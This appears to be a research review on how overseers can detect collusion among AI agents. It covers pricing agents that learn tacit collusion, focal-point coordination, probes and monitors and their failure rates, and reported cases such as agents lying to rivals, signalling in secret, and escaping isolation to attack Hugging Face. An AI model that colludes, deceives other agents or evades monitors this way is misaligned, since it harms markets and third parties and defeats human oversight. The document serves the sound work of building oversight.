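The measured size of such effects depends on the comparison. An earlier paper described language models as an "Artificial Hivemind" because their answers to open-ended prompts were so alike. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the earlier paper compared these answers with answers to unrelated prompts. Much of the similarity came from answering the same prompt, though some remained under a stricter comparison.

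### Similarity against influence

Agents in contact are often similar to begin with, for instance because an operator gave a whole team the same model and instructions. Sociologists call the tendency of similar people to form ties homophily. It makes it hard to tell whether contact made two people alike or they formed a tie because they were already alike.

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) illustrates the problem with the example of two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Joey may have inspired Ian to jump. They may have become friends because both enjoy thrills. Or the jumps may have a common cause, such as the bridge collapsing. Restraining Joey would make Ian less likely to jump only if Joey influences Ian, but a researcher who has only records can't run that test.

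Shalizi and Thomas show that more data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Joey's past behaviour is a clue to how much he likes thrills. Because Ian and Joey are friends, Ian probably has similar tastes, and those tastes affect what Ian does next. Joey's past behaviour therefore predicts Ian's future behaviour even if neither influences the other.

Comparing the two directions of a tie doesn't settle whether one person influences the other either. Some researchers had argued that if Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, a stronger link from Joey's behaviour to Ian's than the reverse is evidence of influence. Shalizi and Thomas simulated networks of 400 people who had no influence on one another. In about 77% of 5,000 simulations, the link from the named friend to the person who named them was still stronger than the reverse.

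An overseer can also make the opposite mistake, attributing similar choices to a shared model when they spread through contact. In another simulation, people belonged to two groups and had most of their ties within their own group. They started with random choices and then repeatedly copied their contacts. After a few hundred steps, group membership predicted people's choices, although it had no direct effect on them. Agents on one model could produce the same pattern if they mostly talk to each other and copy each other's choices.

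According to Shalizi and Thomas, a researcher can separate influence from homophily by recording either the traits that affect behaviour or the traits that determine who forms ties. Researchers can rarely do this with people, but an operator chose each agent's model, prompt and team, and can look them up. The operator also needs to know what the agents read, because a shared environment is another source of confounding, according to *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017).

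### Tacit collusion between pricing agents

Tacit collusion between sellers works if each expects the others to retaliate against a price cut. Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello showed in 2020 that simple learning programs can arrive at it by themselves. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, describes their market and uses a version with four sellers, which works like this:

1. In every period, all four sellers set a price at the same time for similar products that cost 1.00 each to supply.
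2. If each seller maximises its profit for that period alone, given the others' prices, they all charge 1.33 and earn 0.08 each. This is the competitive outcome.
3. If all four charge 2.05, they earn 0.20 each, the most they can earn jointly.
4. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34 in that period and leaves each rival with 0.08.
5. If the others then charge the competitive price for two periods, the seller that cut its price earns 0.34 + 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.50 over three periods. It would have earned 0.60 by staying at 2.05.

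A price cut still pays slightly if retaliation lasts one period (0.42 against 0.40), so the threat has to last longer than that.

Calvano and colleagues studied two sellers that set prices using Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which prices earn the most in the long run. The programs could not communicate, yet they learned to charge more than the competitive price, punish price cuts, and then return to the high price. Lee notes that other researchers dispute what such results mean, because programs that try too few alternatives can also get stuck at high prices. The punishment of price cuts is therefore important evidence of collusion. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) adds that the earlier programs were less of a practical threat because they often needed long training and competitors might exploit them.

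Lee gave each language-model agent a short written instruction to maximise its long-run profit and showed it every seller's prices for the last 20 periods. The instruction didn't mention competitors' strategies or coordination. Lee used a small, cheap model from each of four companies and ran each market 20 times, for 200 periods each time. Markets with four Claude agents captured 79% of the extra profit available from colluding, compared with 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. GPT markets captured none because prices drifted above the most profitable level.

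Mixing models didn't reliably prevent collusion. Only markets with one agent from each company were significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. In mixed markets, Gemini set the highest prices but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which charged slightly less and took its customers. Once prices had settled, Gemini matched a price cut with its own only about one time in five. An overseer who checked whether agents punished price cuts could therefore miss some of these markets, and looking for the most profitable agent would not identify the agent that had raised prices.

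Other details of the deployment matter. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that agents kept prices high when they saw the full history of rivals' prices and set a new price every period. Agents that saw summaries of their own past profits and updated their pricing only every 25 periods moved towards the competitive price when they faced copies of themselves. The two deployments differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

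*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of sellers, all running DeepSeek-R1. Prices were 22% above the competitive level with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. But four sellers still colluded in Lee's Claude and Gemini markets, so an overseer can't assume that a market with several sellers is free of collusion.

### Focal points

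Agents can sometimes coordinate without seeing what the others do. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who each pick a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if they match. Random choices would match 1% of the time, but people do better because many pick 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called such obvious choices focal points.

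In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) separated this kind of coordination from ordinary similarity. They asked 301 people and 16 language models twelve open questions, such as naming a city or a colour, and did not let them communicate. One group was just asked to answer, another was told it would be rewarded for matching a partner, and a third was told it would be rewarded for differing from a partner.

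| Share of pairs that gave the same answer | Just answer | Try to match | Try to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The first column measures similarity when the models had no reason to coordinate, and the increase in the second column shows the effect of trying to match. When asked for a positive number, models chose 1 in 5.8% of cases in the first condition and in 78.8% when the goal was to match. Each model acted on a prediction of what the other would choose, which is a form of coordination even though neither received any information about the other's choice.

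Models don't always find the same focal points as people. Aharon and colleagues tested them on two sets of questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam set but clearly worse on the Nottingham set, where the obvious choice more often depended on culture. Letting models reason longer didn't help. One model often reasoned at length and then picked the first option, although the researchers had shuffled the options. Models from the same family coordinated better than mixed groups.

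### One message for a hundred decisions

A plan can also replace most of the contact between agents. Suppose two agents bid for 100 contracts. Before the first auction, one writes to the other, "You take the odd-numbered contracts and I'll take the even ones." They follow this plan and never write again. The log contains one message, below the minimum of two that Destefanis and Aste required for a lasting contact. An innocent pair that exchanges one status update per contract would have 100 messages and a far higher score.

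A co-action network would miss the two bidders as well, because they never bid for the same contract. Their choices have a correlation of −1, so an analyst who looked for unusually different behaviour would find them. But an operator who divided the work between two agents would produce the same pattern.

A shared file can serve the same purpose as the message, as the shared store did in Abrahamsson and colleagues' experiments. An analyst who suspects a plan should therefore check whether two agents' behaviour changed after a message or a file read, even if the agents have had little contact overall.

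### A thousand agents and two meaningless options

*1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, August 2026) reported that large groups of AI agents could settle on one of two meaningless options. The study it describes first appeared as a preprint, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024). *Science Advances* published the final version in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*.

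The agents had very limited contact. Half of them started with each option. At each step, the program picked one agent at random and showed it every other agent's current choice, listed under random names. The prompt called the other agents "friends" and asked which option the agent wanted to support. It didn't mention agreement or the majority. The agents sent no messages and had no memory of earlier steps.

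De Marzo and colleagues found that for nearly every model, the probability of choosing the first option was close to

P(m) = ½ × (tanh(β × m) + 1)

Here m is the share of the group that supports the first option minus the share that supports the second. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The number β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. If 60% of the group supports the first option, m is 0.2. When β is 1, the next agent chooses that option with a probability of about 60%, so the majority doesn't tend to grow. When β is 2, the probability is 69%, and a small majority tends to become a large one.

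Larger groups need a higher β to reach full agreement, about 3.5 for 1,000 agents, but β usually falls as groups grow. The largest group that can fully agree is therefore about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers found no limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested. The preprint's average for GPT-4 Turbo at 1,000 agents comes from a single run.

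It isn't clear why β falls. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) argues that agents find it harder to notice a small majority in a longer list. But De Marzo and colleagues had found that list length made no major difference to how well models did on simple counting tasks.

A tie-strength score would be of little use here. A message log would be empty, and a log of the choices each agent saw would give all pairs nearly the same score, whether or not the group reached agreement. If each agent updated its choice ten times, for example, every agent would have seen every other agent's choice about ten times.

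### Telling the explanations apart

An operator can test these explanations by accounting for shared inputs, running copies of the agents that never have contact, and interrupting the channel between the original agents. Each explanation predicts a different combination of results, except that a common cause and a focal point predict the same one.

| Why two agents act alike | Correlation after accounting for shared inputs | Agreement between copies without contact | Agreement after messages stop |
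|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Gone | Same | Same |
| Focal point | Gone | Same | Same |
| Messages during the task | Remains | Lower | Lower |
| Plan made in advance | Depends on the plan | Lower | Same |
| Watching each other's prices | Gone if past prices count as an input | Lower | Same |

**Accounting for shared inputs.** The analyst compares agents only within groups of similar cases, such as days with a bulletin. The operator needs a record of everything each agent received and when, including the exact version of its prompt. Even a small gap in this record can change the result a great deal. Some of Fortuna and Bertalanič's runs used a different version of the prompt. When the researchers ignored differences between runs, the correlation between copies rose from about zero to as much as 0.65.

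Accounting for too many inputs is also a mistake, because it can hide coordination. If one agent wrote the bulletin to tell the other what to do, or if both had agreed to treat it as a signal, the correlation would still vanish once the analyst accounted for the bulletin. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) prove that for any pattern of agreement, there is a hidden factor that would explain it completely. The operator should therefore decide which inputs to account for before looking at the results, and should treat anything the agents wrote as possible contact.

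Jo and colleagues also show how hard it is to choose the right factors. When they accounted for the difficulty of each question, the excess agreement between language models shrank sharply and in some cases reversed. But they had estimated difficulty from the same models' answers, so a question that all the models got wrong for a shared reason would count as hard. When they used only OpenAI's models, the correlation almost disappeared, and it returned as they added models from other companies.

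The operator runs copies of the agents with the same model, prompt and inputs but no way to reach one another, and measures how often they agree. In the bulletin example, the copies would agree on 82% of days. If the suspected pair agreed on 90%, contact might explain the difference of eight percentage points. Shalizi and Thomas describe a similar approach for people, using a third person who is just as similar but can't have had any influence.

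Comparing agents with isolated copies requires paying for extra runs and keeping the copies truly isolated, which is difficult if they can find an overlooked cache or file store. The copies must also have the same goals as the agents being checked. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, two copies that were trying to match agreed 72% of the time without contact. An overseer who compared that rate with the 58% for copies that were just answering would wrongly suspect secret messages.

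An operator can test whether messages on a channel cause agents to act alike by blocking the channel on randomly chosen days and comparing the agents' behaviour with other days. The days have to be chosen at random because days when something looks suspicious may already differ from the rest. The operator can also delay messages at random. Delaying a message by three hours should delay the other agent's action if the message prompted it, but not if both agents were responding to a common cause.

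The operator must control the channel and accept some disruption to honest work. The test may also take a long time. If agreement is 90% on days with the channel and 82% on days without it, the operator needs about 150 days of each before the difference is twice its standard error.

Keppo and colleagues altered a channel by limiting one of two pricing agents' access to data on its rival's past prices. Prices fell from 22% to 7% above the competitive level. Making the agents unequal may have caused some of that fall, since prices also fell, to 10% above the competitive level, when one agent was patient and the other cared only about immediate profit. Limiting both agents' access equally would help separate the effect of having less data from the effect of inequality.

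The operator's choice of measure also matters. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiments, teammates' answers became much more alike over three rounds of debate, but were no more accurate than those of agents that revised their answers alone. An operator who measured only accuracy would conclude that the channel had no effect.

Blocking a channel won't reveal a plan that the agents made before the test began, and agents that have another channel may switch to it. It also can't stop agents from coordinating on a focal point, because there is no contact to block. An operator can instead change what the agents see, such as by showing each one the options in a different random order. If the agents were matching by picking the first option, their agreement should fall. To tell a focal point from ordinary similarity, the operator has to change the agents' reason to match, as Ballestero and colleagues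 did.

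## From a strong tie to a finding of collusion

Operators often decide in advance which agents will work closely together. ChatDev and MetaGPT, two frameworks that Destefanis and Aste discuss, give agents fixed roles and pass software projects between them in a set order. In such a team, the agent that writes code will exchange a lot with the agent that works on that code next, so the pair will score highly on any measure of tie strength. Because that score reflects the operator's plan, an overseer also needs evidence of what the contact was for and what it led to in order to show collusion.

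### Permitted and prohibited coordination

Rose, Cullen and colleagues, in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, define collusion by three conditions:

1. The members of a group have communicated, whether directly, through other agents or by observing one another's actions.
2. Each member takes a harmful action.
3. The communication caused the harmful actions, which would not have happened without it.

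A tie score is evidence only of communication. In practice, Rose and colleagues ask for a correlation instead of proof of cause, because an overseer usually can't rerun events without a message to see what changes. This lets an overseer apply the definition to a log, but it also weakens the definition, because two agents that exchange status updates and separately follow the same bad instruction would count as colluding.

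They leave it to the operator to decide which actions are harmful. They also discuss an earlier definition, which required some agents to gain at the expense of others. That definition doesn't fit the July 2026 incident, in which supposedly isolated agents found one another through a package cache. According to Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* (2026), about 700 of those agents went on to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The victim was the company, and no agent ended up worse off.

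An operator therefore has to state what agents may do together before anyone can judge whether a tie is collusive. Two purchasing agents may share suppliers' quotes if they work for the same company but not if they represent rival bidders, and their logs could be identical in both cases.

### Choosing groups to examine

A deployment of n agents contains 2ⁿ − n − 1 groups of two or more, which is 247 groups for 8 agents and 1,048,555 for 20. Nobody can investigate a million groups, but tie scores could provide a shortlist. If the scores divide 20 agents into five clusters of four, each cluster contains 11 possible groups, or 55 in total. The shortlist would miss any group that spans two clusters, and any group that used an unrecorded channel.

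A better shortlist might give less weight to ties that the assigned work explains. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) describes how the structure of work determines the contact it needs. Two agents mainly have to manage the hand-off if one's output is the other's input, but they have to adjust to each other continuously if each one's work keeps affecting the other's. According to *When Coordination Is Avoidable* (2026), a task needs less coordination if new information never makes finished work wrong. For example, agents adding names to a list of suppliers can work almost separately, but agents writing connected steps of a calculation can't.

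Software researchers already compare the contact that work requires with the contact that takes place, and call the match between them socio-technical congruence. *Improving Software Engineering Team Communication Through Stronger Social Networks* (2025) describes how to do this for student teams:

1. List which students worked on which code changes.
2. Mark two changes as dependent if they have any files in common.
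3. Combine these lists to find which students needed to communicate that week.
4. Compare the result with the team's public messages, counting a contact whenever a student wrote in a thread that a teammate had started.

An overseer of AI agents could compare each pair's message count with the usual count for pairs whose work is linked in the same way. Suppose pairs with files in common usually exchange 30 messages and other pairs exchange 2. Agents A and B have files in common and exchange 36 messages, while C and D have none in common and exchange 14. A and B have the stronger tie, but they exchange only 1.2 times the usual number. C and D exchange seven times the usual number, so they would go on the shortlist first.

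No published study appears to have tested this proposal on AI agents, and the evidence from people is not encouraging. In *In Search of Socio-Technical Congruence*, Mauerer, Joblin and colleagues (2021) examined whether congruence in large software projects was related to two measures of quality, the number of bugs and the amount of code that developers changed. They concluded that if congruence matters, its measurable effect "lies elsewhere".

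Agents may also have good reasons for contact that a list of files doesn't show. *When Coordination Is Avoidable* notes that the need to coordinate also depends on what agents know about one another and about the task. In Destefanis and Aste's teams, some innocent agents had no part of the specification and had to ask for everything. A shortlist based on assigned work would have included them.

### Evidence from outcomes

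An overseer can also check whether a group gained from its contact. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues do this in *Colosseum* by measuring regret, which is how much more an agent could have earned by choosing differently while all the others kept their choices:

regret of agent i = best reward i could have had − reward i received

A group's coalition advantage is the average regret of agents outside the group minus the average regret of its members. Suppose four agents, A, B, C and D, each pick a task from a shared list. A and B have a private channel, and they falsely tell C and D that several good tasks are taken.

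| Agent | Reward received | Best reward available | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| D | 6 | 9 | 3 |

The average regret is 0.5 for A and B and 4 for C and D, so the coalition advantage is 3.5.

The measure can miss a simpler scheme. If A and B took the best tasks for themselves, and C and D then chose the best of what was left, no agent could do better by switching alone, so the coalition advantage would be zero.

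*Colosseum* also assumes that the overseer already knows who belongs to the group. An overseer who searched for the group with the highest advantage would always find one, even in an honest run, because some agents make better choices than others. That search would be circular, like Murtuza's first test on the wiki data. A tie score could help because the overseer can use it to select groups by their contact, before looking at who gained.

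Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models on simulated teamwork. They gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, without suggesting that they collude, and compared the results with runs without the channel. In a second set of runs, they told the two agents to maximise their joint reward. A language model also rated the agents' conversations for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Change compared with no private channel | Channel only | Channel and instruction |
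|---|---|---|
| Models with a higher coalition advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose conversation rating rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

An increase in 11 of 19 models is weak evidence that a private channel alone leads to collusion, because about half would show some increase by chance. Across all the models, coalition advantage rose by 0.31 on average (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19), so there may have been no effect. GPT-4.1 mini showed a significant increase in a longer test, but this result is less convincing because the researchers chose the model for that test after its first results were high.

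The average conversation rating rose by 0.51, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71. The increase is clear but small, since a rating of 1 means "very weak hints of collusion". Some of the conversations may have been just teamwork. In one example, an agent used the private channel to say which task it was taking and to suggest that the two avoid duplicates. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of secrecy from that of having an extra channel.

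Agents' messages were a poor guide to their actions. Some agents planned to collude and then chose actions that gave them no advantage, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". Agents running Kimi-K2 failed to gain much even when they could choose before everyone else. Other agents gained an advantage without any sign of a plan in their conversations. Across the 19 models, the correlation between the measure based on messages and the one based on actions was slightly negative and not significant. An overseer who relied on messages alone would therefore accuse some agents that gained nothing and clear some that did gain.

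In a simulated hospital network, coalitions achieved their goals more reliably when they included the agent in charge of supplies. That agent has good reason to contact every department, so a shortlist that discounts ties required by the work could leave out the most effective coalitions.

### Evidence from inside the models

An overseer with access to the models can also examine their activations, which are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. A probe is a simple classifier trained to recognise a pattern in these numbers. Rose and colleagues built a set of tests, NARCBench, to find out whether probes can detect collusion. They trained the probes on runs with committees of four agents. In half the runs, two agents had instructions to collude and a private channel to plan in.

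The probe gives each agent a score, and the overseer then has to reach a judgement about the group. The researchers compared five methods:

- Peak Suspicion takes the highest score.
- Deception Split takes the average of the two highest scores minus the average of the two lowest.
- Asymmetry Probe is a classifier that uses the variance, range and average of the scores, along with the Deception Split.
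- Sorted Concatenation lists the agents' full activations in order of their scores and feeds them to a classifier.
- Activation Alignment ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' activations are to one another.

Suppose the scores are 2.1, 1.9, 0.2 and 0.0 in committee X, and 2.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.0 in committee Y. Peak Suspicion is 2.1 for both. Deception Split is 1.9 for X and 1.15 for Y, because two agents stand out in X and only one does in Y.

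One test was a blackjack game in which an agent secretly signalled the card count to a partner. For each of four models, the best method had an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. But the best method varied between models and tasks, so an overseer wouldn't know in advance which to use.

On six other kinds of scenario, including sabotaged code reviews, the best method caught only 38% of collusion at a false-alarm rate of 1%. This figure is uncertain because, as Mohsin and Rahman point out, these scenarios included at most 36 honest runs, so a single false alarm would put the rate at nearly 3%.

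The probes did worse when nobody had told the agents to collude. In this test, pairs of agents had to check each other's work, but a software fault stopped them from sending enough of it, and some approved the work anyway. Three of the five methods did no better than guessing, and the best had an AUROC of 0.73. It isn't clear that these agents were colluding, since they mentioned coordination in only 2 of 229 cases and may just have judged badly.

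Deception Split works only if the overseer knows how many agents are colluding. Mohsin and Rahman used a scan that doesn't need this number. It looks for the group C with the highest value of

S(C) = (average score in C − average score outside C) / √(1/|C| + 1/(n − |C|))

where |C| is the number of agents in the group. For any given size, the best group consists of the agents with the highest scores, so the scan has to check only 19 groups for 20 agents. In committee X, S is 1.21 for the top agent alone, 1.90 for the top two and 1.21 for the top three, so the scan picks the top two.

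An overseer who has a probe score for every agent can therefore search all the groups without a shortlist based on ties. The shortlist would be more useful for slower checks, such as reading messages or working out what each agent could have earned.

### Agents that refuse to collude

In the NARCBench committees, every colluder had an instruction to collude and no honest agent did. A probe could therefore do well just by recognising the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman tested this by adding agents that received the same instruction and a note saying they had decided not to follow it. These agents then refused in the private channel.

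The NARCBench probe distinguished colluders from refusers no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.46. The researchers then trained their own probe with refusers among the honest examples, and its AUROC was 1.00. But when they removed the instruction and the private messages from the agents' input and scored the same public messages again, the AUROC fell to 0.61. The probe had mostly relied on the instruction and the private messages, though some of the drop may be because it had never seen input with these parts missing. On a second task and with two other models, the AUROC fell less, to between 0.75 and 0.80.

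To look for the decision itself, the researchers gave agents the instruction and let each one choose; 1,802 joined the scheme and 560 refused. A probe trained on these choices couldn't rely on the instruction, because every agent had it. The probe separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73 after the researchers removed the instruction. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, its best version caught only 45% of collusion attempts.

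The timing of the test also matters. A simple rule that flagged any committee with a vote for the colluders' option had an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote, but it detected nothing before the vote, when an overseer could still have prevented the decision.

The public discussion did little to reveal collusion before the vote, because in more than half of the attempts no colluder argued for the group's option. The best detector that the researchers could build from public positions caught only 5% of all attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. However, most attempts in which no colluder argued for the option failed, and they made up only 19% of the successful ones.

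### Honest agents with a private channel

The honest agents with private channels were told that the chair wanted a few members to compare notes and make sure nobody overlooked any evidence. Like the colluders, they exchanged private messages before each round of public discussion. A tie score that counted private messages would therefore be about the same for both groups, and also for refusers, who used the channel to say no.

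Detectors that look for unusual activations have a similar problem. Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt a published detector, AcMAS, which flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents. Their version flagged 88% of colluders, but also 85% of refusers, 76% of honest agents with a private channel and 19% of agents with no extra instructions.

Suppose 5% of the agents that use private channels are colluding and the rest are honest. The share of colluders among the flagged agents would be

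(0.05 × 0.88) / (0.05 × 0.88 + 0.95 × 0.76) = 0.057

or 5.7%, so the flag would be almost worthless. Even the probe that learned from agents' choices produced its worst false alarms on honest agents that coordinated in private. Any detector that treats private contact as suspicious is likely to flag many honest teams.

An operator can avoid this problem by prohibiting private channels where the work doesn't require them. Any contact on such a channel then breaks a rule, whatever its purpose, so a record of the contact is enough to show a violation. But agents can also find partners through ordinary public talk that monitors often fail to flag, as Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Else Is In?*.

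### What a flag justifies

A strong or unexpected tie is a reason to look more closely at a group. How much more evidence an overseer needs depends on what they plan to do. If acting against an innocent group costs c, and acting against a guilty one prevents harm worth h, action is worthwhile when the probability of guilt is above

c / (c + h)

Suppose collusion would do 100 units of harm, reading a group's messages would do 1, and shutting down an innocent team would do 50. Reading the messages is worthwhile if the probability of guilt is above about 1%, but a shutdown only if it is above 33%. If the probability is 5.7%, as in the AcMAS example, the overseer should read the messages and leave the team running.

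Reviewing private messages can also disrupt a scheme. In another *Colosseum* experiment, two agents were told to collude, while a language model read their private channel and reported on the public board any agreement they made about tasks. The coalition advantage fell from 3.8 to 0.4 on average over 40 pairs of runs. Every run contained a coalition, so the experiment doesn't show how the reviewer would treat honest agents. It would probably expose many of them, because it was told to flag any private agreement about who would take which task, even if the agreement harmed nobody else.

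A language model can also be useless as a reviewer. When the NARCBench researchers told Claude Sonnet 5 to look for suspicious behaviour, it marked every run as collusion, according to Oxford Engineering. An overseer should therefore test a reviewer on honest teams before relying on it.

If the messages don't settle the question, the overseer can start logging more channels. This does little harm to an innocent group, and the extra records of honest work help set the threshold for future alarms. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe between committee votes and code reviews, a threshold chosen for a 1% false alarm rate gave 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other. They recommend resetting the threshold with honest runs of the new task, which requires no known colluders.

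Separating the agents does more harm if the suspicion is wrong. Agents that only hand over finished work may still be able to do so through a channel the overseer reads. Agents that have to adjust to each other continuously may fail at the task, and the operator then loses useful work without stopping any collusion. When collusion is rare, most flagged pairs are innocent, so an overseer who separated every flagged pair would mostly break up honest teams.

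An operator can take some precautions without accusing any agent of collusion. In a *Colosseum* scheduling task, colluding agents spread false claims about when another agent was available, and other agents believed them in 8 of 40 cases. When the researchers gave every agent the true schedule, that fell to 0 of 40. An operator can share accurate records like this without knowing who is colluding, and honest agents can use them too.
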